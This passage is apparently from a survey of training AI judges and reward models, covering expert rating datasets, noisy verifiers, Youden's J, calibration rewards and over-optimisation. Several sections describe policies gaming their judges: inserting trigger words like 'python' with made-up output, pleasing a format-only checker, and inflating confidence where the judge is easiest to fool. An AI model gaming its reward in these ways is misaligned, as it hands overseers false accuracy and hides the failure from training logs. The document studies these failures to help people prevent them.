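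Cooper and colleagues measured disagreement as a weighted average of the differences between two raters' scores, with half the weight on the overall score. On the 209 critiques that Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld both rated, Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139. The ratings of GPT-5, the best model in the 2025 tests, differed from Cooper's by 0.208.

Four to six people also rated a random set of 52 critiques, then discussed their disagreements in meetings for seven or eight hours. They were supposed to change a rating only if an argument convinced them, not just because others disagreed. Before the discussion, each person's ratings differed from the final group average by 0.081 to 0.127. Afterwards the range was 0.058 to 0.069, compared with 0.169 for GPT-5. The later figures make the raters look somewhat better than they are, because the average includes each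 person's own ratings and they had spent hours trying to persuade one another.

Rechecking ratings also helped without discussion. Cooper's first ratings differed from the final average by 0.123, and the difference fell to 0.077 after Cooper rechecked most of them. A developer with little expert time might do well to use some of it to have experts recheck their own ratings.

Most large disagreements arose because raters read a text differently or expected different amounts of detail. They narrowed nearly all of these disagreements to 0.3 or less, including one about a critique whose conclusion some raters accepted and others rejected. That case is good evidence that people can agree about an argument while disagreeing about its conclusion.

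Three large disagreements remained. One was over a critique of the claim that only other people's actions can make a person unfree. According to the critique, it would be odd to call someone whose government removed their legs at birth unfree to walk, but not someone born without legs. Cooper gave the critique 0.35 overall, and three other raters gave it between 0.70 and 0.78. Further discussion could hardly settle this, because the score depends on how compelling the rater finds the comparison.

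Cooper and colleagues evaluated models mainly on how they ranked critiques. If a model puts two critiques of the same position in the wrong order, its error is the difference between the human scores. Reversing critiques that a person rated 0.9 and 0.2 gives an error of 0.7, whereas reversing critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43 gives an error of only 0.02. The average error was 0.173 for random ratings, 0.146 for GPT-4o and 0.080 for GPT-5. Letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference. Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers had trained this reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that it didn't carry over to judging critiques.

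Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that the dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings by August 2026. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, a model's score on the dataset is now 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average. Human ratings are noisy, so even an ideal judge would score only about 85. The best models still scored well below that, but Cooper and colleagues expected them to start approaching it within about a year.

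A judge's high score can be misleading, because the judge could do well by recognising who wrote a critique. The model-written critiques are mostly weak, and the researchers' own long critiques are almost always strong.

### A judge that answers with one digit

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a post from August 2026, describes how researchers trained Qwen 3.6-27B on these ratings. Their judge works in three steps:

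1. The prompt contains the position, the critique and a scoring guide, and asks for a single digit from 0 to 9.
2. The model writes no reasoning. The researchers read off the probability it gives to each of the ten digits as its next token.
3. The rating is the average of the digits, weighted by those probabilities, like the reward that Lee and colleagues used for summaries.

The method involves no random sampling, so the same prompt always gets the same rating. It also suits a dataset of expert ratings, because training a judge to reason well would require examples of good reasoning, which take experts much longer to produce. Before training, Qwen's ranking error was only slightly higher when it answered without reasoning (0.108) than when it reasoned first (0.100).

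In training, the researchers gave the judge a target probability for every digit, following a bell curve (a Gaussian) centred on the expert's rating:

target for digit d ∝ exp(−(d − r)² / 2σ²)

Here r is the expert's rating on the 0–9 scale and σ sets the width of the curve. If the expert's rating is 4.5 and σ is 1, the target probabilities are about 35% each for 4 and 5, 13% each for 3 and 6, and under 2% each for 2 and 7. The cross-entropy penalty is smallest when the judge's probabilities match these targets.

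Two simpler choices both have problems. If the penalty depended only on the weighted average, a judge could avoid any penalty on a critique rated 4.5 by putting 50% on 0 and 50% on 9, even though it gave no probability to a middling rating. If the target were a single digit, near misses would count as much as large ones. When the expert's digit is 7, a judge with 40% on 7 and 60% on 6 would get the same penalty as one with 40% on 7 and 60% on 0. The bell curve penalises the second judge far more. It also reflects the uncertainty in the ratings, since the difference of 0.139 between Oesterheld and Cooper is more than one digit on this scale.

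The researchers split the data into training and test sets in five different ways and trained a judge on each training set. Training lowered ranking error on all five test sets and closed about half the gap between untrained Qwen and Claude Opus 4.8, which reasoned before rating. The training sets were much smaller than those in the previous sections. One had 343 critiques, compared with the 720,341 pairs in SciJudgeBench.

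Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. One test set had 58 model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. Untrained Qwen rated 29% of them 0.9 or higher, and the trained judge rated none that high. For 42 equally bad critiques by people, the share fell from 10% to 0%. The judge's ranking of critiques also improved, which wouldn't have happened if it had only learned to rate everything lower. With only 58 model-written critiques, the true share of such critiques that the trained judge overrates this much could still be as high as about 5%. Untrained Qwen may also look worse here than it would elsewhere, because Cooper and colleagues had used other models to select critiques, including some that those models overrated.

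The researchers tested the judge on reworded critiques to check whether it had merely learned to spot a model's writing style. The judge kept its advantage over untrained Qwen, and its ratings hardly changed, so it probably didn't rely on particular wording. But some superficial cues could survive rewording, such as a stock objection that models often make. A harder test would change the argument while keeping the wording, as with the two critiques of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs.

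In Mandarin translation, the trained judge did worse than untrained Qwen on two of the five test sets. The researchers suspected they had stopped training too early, so they trained a judge for longer on one of the five divisions. The table shows the ranking errors of the judge trained for longer.

| Language of the critiques | Untrained | 3 passes through the data | 12 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
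| English | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Mandarin | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

Longer training helped a lot, even though this judge was trained on only 262 critiques. But three passes had already improved the Mandarin results on this division, so the experiment doesn't show that longer training would fix the two divisions where the Mandarin results got worse.

When the post appeared, nobody had trained a policy against this judge. The researchers named that as the next step and expected reward hacking to be a major problem. The test critiques all came from the same collection as the training critiques, but training would push a policy toward new kinds of critique that the judge overrates.

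### Going back to the expert during training

One remedy is to keep consulting the expert as the policy changes, as Christiano and colleagues did with their video clips in 2017. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, did this with written comments. They were interested in tasks where an expert can judge an answer well but has time for only a small fraction of the answers that training produces. A cheaper judge stands in for the expert most of the time:

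1. Train the policy with the stand-in judge's scores as the reward.
2. Every 50 updates, have the expert score 100 of the policy's new answers. Continue if the scores are holding up.
3. If the expert's scores have clearly fallen, the policy has begun to over-optimise the stand-in's reward. Stop, and have the expert comment on fresh answers.
4. Use the comments to update the stand-in judge, then resume training.

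The frequent checks are there because Ye and Benton found over-optimisation hard to reverse once it had happened.

They tried this on two tasks. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for the best first experiment to run on a proposal in AI alignment research. The stand-in judge was based on the same model as the policy. The "expert" was also a language model, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Opus 4.5 for the plans, which wrote a detailed critique and then a score out of 100. Using a model made it affordable to find out what would happen if the expert supplied every reward. Training that way raised the expert's scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. Ye and Benton report their other results as a share of that gain:

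gap recovered = gain with the stand-in judge / gain when the expert supplies every reward

The table gives the results for stories, with approximate numbers of expert gradings.

| Source of the reward | Expert gradings | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-in judge, no comments | Only to decide when to stop | 8% |
| Stand-in judge with a rubric based on the comments | 3,000 | Up to 35% |
| Stand-in judge trained on the comments, small batches | 7,500 | About 80% |
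| Stand-in judge trained on the comments, large batches | 50,000 | 100% |
| Expert | 150,000 | 100% by definition |

To make a rubric, the expert model condensed ten of its own gradings into a scoring guide for the stand-in judge. Most of the expert's work went into choosing the best of 20 rubrics, which took 800 gradings, and into the regular checks, which took more. Rewriting the rubric in later rounds barely helped. For research plans, rubrics recovered about 35% of the gap, no better than the 39% recovered with the stand-in judge without any comments.

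Training the judge on the expert's critiques worked much better. For research plans, it recovered the whole gap with a tenth of the expert gradings. In these runs, Ye and Benton updated the judge at fixed intervals instead of waiting for the expert's scores to fall.

Fresh comments helped. When the researchers restarted the story training from the beginning, judges from the second and third rounds could recover the whole gap, but the first-round judge couldn't because it had learned only from stories written before the policy's training. This is a reason to be cautious about any judge trained on a fixed set of ratings, including the conceptual reasoning judge.

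The method saves a lot of expert time but still needs a lot of it. If a person took ten minutes to grade each story, 150,000 gradings would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 working years. The 7,500 gradings would take 1,250 hours, about eight months of full-time work. At the same speed, all 2,140 LMCA ratings would take less than 360 hours.

The results may not carry over to human experts, who might be less consistent or comment in less detail. Opus, the expert model, both supplied the feedback and measured the gain, so recovering 100% of the gap means matching the Opus scores that direct training achieved. Nobody ran the planned experiments to see whether they were any good.

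### What the comments add

Ye and Benton also trained a judge to predict the expert's scores without using the comments. It had as much data as the judge that recovered the whole gap, but the policy was over-optimising the judge's reward within 200 updates of each round. Another version used the comments without the expert's scores. It recovered about 80% of the gap, as did a version that used both with the same small amount of data.

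This is fairly good evidence that an expert's reasons are worth collecting. However, the judge trained on scores output a number directly, while the others wrote a critique before scoring, so some of the benefit could come from writing the critique rather than from training on the expert's reasons.

The conceptual reasoning judge learned from ratings alone and answers without reasoning, like the version that failed fastest. Its accuracy on existing critiques is therefore weak evidence that it would remain reliable as a reward.

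### When one expert supplies the ratings

Willison (2024), in *Creating a LLM-as-a-Judge that drives business results*, passes on advice from Hamel Husain, who writes about testing AI products, that one expert is better than many because the scores stay consistent. A judge can learn a consistent standard from fewer examples. If several people with different standards each rate some of the critiques, some of the apparent differences in quality are differences between raters.

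But the judge will also learn the expert's personal views as if they were part of the standard. Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques in the larger dataset. A judge trained on those ratings would learn to score the comparison about legs low, although three of the four raters thought it was a strong argument.

Adding raters helps most if they think differently from one another. Cooper, Oesterheld and two of the other raters now work at Redwood Research, and Oesterheld has published on decision theory, one of the subjects in the dataset. Their agreement shows that people with similar interests can apply the rubric in the same way, but not whether philosophers from another tradition would give similar ratings. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results.

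One position in the dataset is that using IVF to select a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. One critique of this position is that selection harms nobody, because the child would otherwise not have existed. The critique relies on a person-affecting view, in which an act can be wrong only if it is worse for somebody. Many people find that view intuitive, but philosophers have raised well-known objections to it. A rater who counts those objections will give the critique a lower score than one who considers only the critique itself. The raters tried to balance these approaches but didn't always agree on how. If everyone on the panel found the objections decisive, the ratings would agree closely and the judge would learn one side of an open debate. Having a few outsiders rate a sample of the same critiques would at least show where the panel's shared views affect the ratings.

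Averaging can hide such disagreements. Another position recommends moving households to mix ethnic groups, and a critique replies that people have a right to choose where they live. Four raters scored the critique 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70. The average of 0.42 suggests that the critique is mediocre, but the raters who gave the lowest and highest scores did not think so.

### Graded ratings and yes-or-no labels

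Many critiques weaken a position somewhat without refuting it. For example, one position is that approval voting, where people can vote for as many candidates as they like, has several advantages, including that it frees them from having to vote strategically. One critique is that someone who likes A and B but hates C still has to guess who might win before deciding whether to vote for B. Four raters found this critique almost entirely correct but gave it only 0.27 to 0.35 overall, because it undermines just one of the claimed advantages. If the label only recorded whether a critique refutes the position, this one would get a 0, the same score as a nonsensical critique.

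Distinguishing between poor critiques matters most early in training, when a policy may produce nothing better. Suppose it writes eight critiques, four that deserve a score of 0.05 and four that deserve 0.35. If a critique needs 0.5 to pass, all eight get a reward of 0 and GRPO makes no update. If the scores themselves are used as rewards, the better critiques each get an advantage of +1 and the worse ones get −1.

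GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so if it compares two answers rated 0.40 and 0.42, it gives them the same advantages as two answers rated much further apart. Differences that small are mostly noise. Cooper and colleagues found that when ratings between about 0.2 and 0.8 differed by less than 0.3, the raters sometimes could give no concrete reason for the difference. Near the ends of the scale, even the gap between 0.01 and 0.1 usually had a clear explanation. A developer could leave out the division, as Dr. GRPO does, so that a small difference in ratings has only a small effect, or round the ratings to a few levels that experts can reliably tell apart.

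A graded rating is therefore worth the extra effort when most answers would fall on the same side of any pass mark and experts can rate the differences between them consistently. When experts agree only on which answers are clearly good or clearly bad, a yes-or-no label loses little information. Husain recommends yes-or-no verdicts over scores from 1 to 5, with a written critique explaining each verdict. A critique can note that the point about approval voting is correct but minor, which a bare "no" leaves out. Ye and Benton didn't test yes-or-no verdicts, but their results support collecting critiques.

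## What a right-or-wrong reward teaches when the judge makes mistakes

Yes-or-no verdicts are simple to train on, but some of them will be wrong. The damage depends partly on how often the judge accepts wrong answers or rejects correct ones, but more on whether the policy can learn to cause these mistakes.

### Youden's J

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects. If every accepted answer earns 1 and every rejected answer earns 0, then on average

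reward for a correct answer = 1 − false-negative rate

reward for a wrong answer = false-positive rate

J = 1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate

J is the average reward for correct answers minus the average reward for wrong ones. The statistician William Youden proposed it in 1950 for rating medical tests. A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that tosses a coin has a J of 0, and so does one that accepts everything. If J is negative, wrong answers earn more on average than correct ones.

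GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, which doesn't change the difference in average reward between correct and wrong answers, and then divides by the standard deviation σ of the group's rewards. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) showed that in a large group, correct answers therefore get an average advantage J/σ higher than that of wrong answers.

Gupta and Joshi cite a language model that judged answers to MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, with a false-positive rate of 33.6% and a false-negative rate of 16.2%, so J was 0.502. Suppose a judge of research claims had the same error rates, and a policy wrote 1,000 claims of which 200 were correct. The judge would accept about 168 of the correct claims and 269 of the 800 wrong ones, so only 38% of the rewarded claims would be correct.

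Training would still push the right way on average. The mean reward is 0.436 and σ is 0.496, so

average advantage of a correct claim = (0.838 − 0.436) / 0.496 = +0.81

average advantage of a wrong claim = (0.336 − 0.436) / 0.496 = −0.20

Most of the rewards go to wrong claims because there are four times as many of them as right ones, but each wrong claim is less likely to be rewarded than a right claim. With a perfect judge, the averages would be +2.00 for right claims and −0.50 for wrong ones, so this judge's signal is about 40% as strong.

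The table uses error rates that Gupta and Joshi collected from several studies. The last two columns follow from those rates.

| Judge | False positives | False negatives | J | Correct share of rewarded answers, if 20% of all answers are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 | 100% |
| Language model, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | 38% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 | 88% |
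| Weak language model, medical rubrics | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.83 | 69% |
| Weak language model, science rubrics | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.76 | 55% |

Judges with a similar J can reward very different mixtures of answers, as in the second and third rows. The judges were tested on different material, so the rows don't rank them. For AceMath, researchers made the wrong answers by altering correct ones. The rubric judges' "errors" are disagreements with a panel of stronger models, which could also be wrong. None of the rates comes from judging whether new research claims are true, which is probably harder.

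### Learning, drifting and unlearning

Rad and colleagues used J to predict the course of training. If p is the policy's probability of giving a wrong answer to some prompt, then in their simplest model

rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. Everything after the minus sign is positive except possibly J, so the sign of J decides the direction:

- If J is above 0, wrong answers become rarer until they disappear.
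- If J is 0, training has no consistent direction.
- If J is below 0, wrong answers take over.

In this model, a noisy judge with a positive J slows training but doesn't change where it ends up. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate", and estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the computation needed.

They tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,239 Python programming problems. Unit tests supplied the true verdicts, and a program flipped some of them at random. They ran each setting five times, with 1,410 updates per run. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

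| J | False positives | False negatives | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear. None of the noisy runs had caught up when training stopped, so the results don't show that they eventually would have.

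*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested that part of the prediction on smaller Qwen2.5 models and GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Sampling more answers per prompt gave sharply diminishing returns and didn't close the accuracy gap. This is evidence against the idea that more computation can make up for a poor judge, although sampling more answers per prompt is not the same as training for longer.

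In theory, the gap can also last when GRPO includes its penalty for drifting from the reference model. Rad and colleagues showed that training then settles where the effects of the reward and the penalty balance. A lower J weakens the reward's effect, so the policy settles at a lower accuracy however long it trains. Their experiments left out the penalty.

The two projects also differ in which error did more damage: false positives in Rad and colleagues' runs at J = 0.3, and false negatives in the GSM8K runs. The policy's accuracy may explain this. False positives hurt more when most answers are wrong, because the judge has more chances to make them. For example, if 12.8% of answers are correct and each group has eight answers, the average advantage of correct answers is 0.75 higher than that of wrong answers when the judge makes only false negatives, and 0.60 higher when it makes only false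 positives. If 87.2% of answers are correct, the two figures swap. Rad and colleagues' model started out solving 12.8% of its programming problems, and models usually solve a larger share of school mathematics problems.

### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows both error rates can undo their average effect by changing the reward:

corrected reward = (reward − false-positive rate) / J

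With the MATH-500 judge, an accepted answer would earn 1.32 and a rejected one −0.67. Correct answers would then earn 1 on average and wrong ones 0, as with a perfect judge. Individual rewards would be noisier, and the noise would grow as J approaches 0.

GRPO's normalisation would cancel this change, so *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) adds a further correction for the division by the standard deviation. In its experiments, the corrections improved accuracy by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in code. They assume that the judge treats all wrong answers alike and all correct answers alike.

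### When the policy can control the errors

The predictions from J rely on the same assumption, that among equally correct answers the judge's mistakes do not depend on anything the policy can control, such as wording, length or format. Rad and colleagues satisfied this assumption by flipping verdicts at random.

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, compared a judge that flips some of its verdicts at random with one that checks only the format of an answer. The policy was a 1-billion-parameter model that solved 18.3% of GSM8K's test problems before training. Training with an accurate judge raised this to 44.4%. When the judge flipped 10% of its verdicts at random, two runs reached 42.1% and 45.9%, so the flips had almost no effect.

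With the format judge, accuracy reached only 26.0% and 22.5%. At the start, nearly all correct answers and about 93% of wrong ones had the right format, which gives a J of about 0.07. Because J was above zero, the simple model predicts slow but steady learning. But the policy could control the format. Once 97% of its answers were properly formatted, it was earning almost the maximum reward and had little left to learn from this judge.

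Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added different errors to an accurate checker to see how they would affect a policy's training. The policy had to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B, which got 20.6% of such problems right before training.

| Error added to the checker | Accuracy after training |
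|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% |
| Rejects answers that contain a common formatting mark | 85.2% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% |

The policy had to learn some arithmetic to exploit the 10% tolerance, but exact answers earned no extra reward. To exploit "Certainly", it started its answers with the word and then mostly calculated correctly. It exploited "python" by writing text that looked like Python code and making up the output. Because this earned the full reward, the policy lost its ability to do the sums.

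To explain why one word did so much more harm than the other, Egashira and colleagues calculated each trigger's "conditional advantage", which is the average advantage a perfect judge would have given the answers containing it. It is positive if those answers tend to be better than the policy's other answers and negative if they tend to be worse.

They then trained a separate model for each of 51 three-word triggers. "To the result" appeared in 12.1% of answers at the start and had a positive conditional advantage. Accuracy for that model levelled off at 68%. "Reason step by" was about as common at the start but had a negative conditional advantage. Its model ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering, and accuracy fell to 2%. "Let me verify" also had a negative conditional advantage but started at only 5.9%. It died out before the policy could exploit it, and accuracy reached 89%.

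The "reason step by" judge had a J of about 0.85 before training, because it accepted every correct answer and only those wrong answers that contained the phrase. The judge that accepted a random half of wrong answers had a J of 0.5 but did little harm. A developer choosing between the two by J would have picked the one that ruined the policy.

A trigger also has to work reliably for the policy to exploit it. When "python" worked only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it, and training was nearly as good as with an accurate checker. A wrong answer containing the word received an average reward of 0.5, while a correct answer received 1, so the policy still had a reason to get the sum right. When a trigger always works, a wrong answer containing it also receives 1, so correctness adds no reward.

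The policy also has to find the trigger. A version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python" during the experiment, so that flaw did not harm it.

Policies can also learn to avoid false negatives, but the incentive to do so is usually useful. When the checker rejected every answer written in English, Qwen switched to Chinese and then learned the arithmetic. The other model, OLMo3-7B, got past the language detector by inserting repetitive words.

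The experiment used planted errors on one simple task, whereas real judges have several overlapping flaws. Still, the main pattern held for three training algorithms and for a 32-billion-parameter model, and policies have found such triggers in real judges too. A research judge that gives too much credit for a reported p-value could be exploited in the same way, since any policy can write "p < 0.01".

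### Why the training log doesn't reveal the problem

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when the reward rises while correctness falls. Suppose the judge accepts 40% of a policy's answers and a quarter of those are wrong, so 30% of all answers are both accepted and correct. If the judge later accepts 60% of answers but 60% of those are wrong, the average reward rises from 0.40 to 0.60, while the share of answers that are both accepted and correct falls to 24%. In general, this happens when the fraction of accepted answers that are correct falls by a larger factor than the acceptance rate rises.

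Wrong answers that the judge rewards can become more common with each update, because the larger their share of the rewarded answers, the more they influence the next one. Their share doesn't have to keep growing, though, because the direction of training also depends on how similar the wrong answers are to the correct ones. If learning to give correct answers also makes the wrong ones less likely, this effect can outweigh the self-reinforcement.

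Moya and colleagues also proved that a developer can't detect the problem from the training record alone, meaning the prompts, answers, verdicts and anything calculated from them. The judge could give the same verdicts in a world where every accepted answer is correct and in a world where half of them are wrong. Training would proceed identically in both, so no program that uses only this record could tell them apart. The proof assumes that nobody knows anything else about which answers are correct. A person who read a few of the "python" answers would notice the made-up output at once, but reading a new research claim may not be enough to tell whether it is correct.

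### Why studies disagree about noisy rewards

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that a policy could tolerate a fair amount of noise. Zhu and Kang (2026) argued the opposite in *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Gupta and Joshi surveyed 58 studies and concluded that most of the disagreement comes from testing different kinds of error.

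Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs. In their main experiments, they reversed every test result in some groups of answers. With 20% of groups reversed, the average score was within one point of the score without noise, and with 30% it was about two points lower. Reversing a group flips the sign of every advantage but keeps its size, so when 20% of groups are reversed, they cancel out another 20% that are unreversed, and 60% of the signal remains on average.

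Reversing the test results of individual answers did more harm than reversing those of whole groups. The best score was 0.900 without noise, 0.891 when 10% of whole groups were reversed, and 0.864 when 10% of individual answers were reversed. These differences are rough because the validation set had only 90 problems and there were only two runs with individual reversals. An error on one answer can change the advantage of other answers in its group. If one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65, but if the judge also accepts one wrong answer, both get +1.73.

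Zhu and Kang's errors were less random, because they replaced answers in the key with wrong answers the model had given. According to Gupta and Joshi, this reduced average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Such labels reward mistakes the policy already tends to make. Correcting for the error rates didn't help, even using the true rates. But since each question had a different wrong answer, the policy couldn't exploit them all with one trick, and accuracy declined gradually instead of collapsing.

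Labels for research claims are likely to contain errors of this sort. A policy trained on the same papers as the judge will tend to share its mistakes, just as people who learned from the same textbooks once shared the mistaken belief that humans have 48 chromosomes. Flipping labels at random is a poor model of these shared mistakes. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) also points out that experiments with random flips often draw new errors on each pass through the data, whereas a faulty set of tests makes the same mistake on the same task every time.

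The effect of these errors also depends on the model and training settings. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when 40% of questions had reversed rewards, compared with 75.9% without noise, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. In a different setup, with a penalty for drift and no limit on the size of each step, randomly reversing rewards lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

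Some models improve even when the reward contains no information. With random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 from correct ones, while Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about why. Qwen may have already seen the test questions, or the training algorithm may have amplified habits the model already had. One model's improvement on an old benchmark therefore doesn't show that the judge's verdicts were informative.

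A judge that is good enough for training may still be too noisy to pick a single best answer. In Hou's experiments, randomly flipping 10% of the judge's verdicts did not measurably harm training, but it removed 43% of the possible benefit of picking the best-rated of 32 answers. If three of the 32 answers are correct, a judge with a 10% error rate accepts about 2.7 correct answers and 2.9 wrong ones, so a pick from the accepted answers is about as likely to be wrong as right. In training, these errors average out over thousands of groups of answers.

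### Rewarding honest confidence

Even with a perfect judge, a right-or-wrong reward doesn't discourage guessing. A correct guess earns 1, the same as a correct answer with good grounds, and answering "I don't know" usually earns 0, so guessing scores at least as well.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, asked the policy to state its confidence along with its answer. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses

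reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0 and confidence is a number from 0 to 1. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters have used since 1950.

Suppose the policy has a 60% chance of being right. If it states a confidence of 0.6, it earns 1 − 0.16 = 0.84 when it is right and −0.36 when it is wrong. On average, that is 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36. If it states 1.0, it earns 1 when right and −1 when wrong, for an average of 0.20. In general, with a chance p of being right,

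average reward = p² − (confidence − p)²

The second term is zero only when the stated confidence equals p, so reporting confidence honestly gives the highest reward. The remaining term, p², grows with p, so the policy should also choose the answer most likely to be correct.

Not every reward for confidence has both properties. If the logarithmic penalty used for reward models replaces the Brier term, an honest policy with a 60% chance of being right receives an average reward of −0.07. It could receive nearly 0 by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating almost no confidence in it. Doubling the weight of the Brier term creates the same problem for hard questions, where an honest policy with a 30% chance of being right receives −0.12 on average.

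Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer without the evidence. They measured calibration error by grouping answers with similar stated confidence and comparing each group's confidence with its accuracy.

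| Measure | Untrained | Right-or-wrong reward | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy on six other datasets | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error on those datasets | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. The comparison slightly favours RLCR, because the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards was never trained to state its confidence. A separate classifier trained to predict that model's mistakes had a calibration error of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 elsewhere. This is not much worse than RLCR's, but using the classifier requires running a second model.

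A low calibration error also doesn't mean that the stated confidence is very informative. A model that is right 62% of the time could reach zero calibration error by stating 62% for every answer. RLCR's confidence is more informative than that, but it still often fails to separate correct answers from wrong ones. In a random pair of one correct and one wrong HotpotQA answer, the correct one had the higher stated confidence 69% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards.

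Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared a wider range of such rewards in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They worked out which ones can reward a policy for deliberately answering wrongly, and found that policies trained on those sometimes did so on ordinary datasets. Rewards that met their conditions for avoiding this incentive resisted the problem. Damani and colleagues had tried some of the exploitable rewards without finding clear evidence of exploitation.

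Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to a quiz with an option to abstain. A correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), so answering scores better on average than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above t. With t at 0.75, for instance, a wrong answer loses 3 points. The RLCR reward is the average score from playing this quiz with t drawn at random, with low values more likely, and answering whenever the stated confidence is above t. Changing the distribution of t makes the policy lean towards overconfidence or underconfidence. A developer who considers a confident false claim worse than a hesitant true one could choose a reward that favours underconfidence.

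### Confidence when the judge is fallible

Tan and colleagues assume that each question has a well-defined set of correct answers. When a fallible judge supplies the label, "correct" in the RLCR formula means "accepted", and the policy learns to state its chance of being accepted. If the judge's errors are random, the confidence that earns the most is

confidence = false-positive rate + J × chance of being right

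For the MATH-500 judge, that gives these values:

| Chance of being right | Confidence that earns the most |
|---|---|
| 0% | 34% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 60% | 64% |
| 100% | 84% |

The policy would express uncertainty about claims it could identify as true and would give a 34% chance to claims it could identify as false. A developer who knew the judge's error rates could correct the stated probabilities, for example by converting 44% back to 20%.

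This conversion doesn't work if the judge's errors depend on what the policy writes. Suppose the policy can give either an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right or a wrong answer containing a phrase that always gets it accepted. The honest answer earns about 0.41 on average (0.64²), while the wrong answer earns 1 if the policy states 100% confidence. The reward therefore teaches the policy to state the most confidence when it is most likely to fool the judge.

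Shared mistakes have a similar effect even when the policy does nothing to trick the judge. If 19th-century physicists had been the judge, a policy would have learned to state high confidence in the aether, and a calibration test based on their verdicts would not have detected the error.

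## How models learn to fool the judge and what reduces it

When a policy learns to fool its judge, the reward and the true accuracy usually rise together at first, because doing the task better is one way to win more favourable verdicts. Then accuracy peaks and falls while the reward keeps rising. A developer without an answer key sees only the reward, so the run still looks like a success.

### Over-optimisation

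Stiennon and colleagues had already seen such over-optimisation in their work on summaries. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. Then they optimised a policy against a small reward model and scored the results with the large one, treating its scores as the truth.

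They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, involves no training: the policy writes n answers, and the small reward model picks its favourite. Either way, the true score rose, peaked and fell, and it followed a simple formula:

true score after best-of-n sampling = d × (α − β × d)

true score after reinforcement learning = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It measures how far the answers have moved from those of the starting policy, which scores 0. α reflects the gains from optimisation, and β reflects the damage from optimising too far. Both depend on the small reward model.

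If α is 1 and β is 0.2, best-of-n sampling reaches its highest true score, 1.25, when d is 2.5, which means picking from about 1,400 answers. Picking from more answers than that lowers the true score. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

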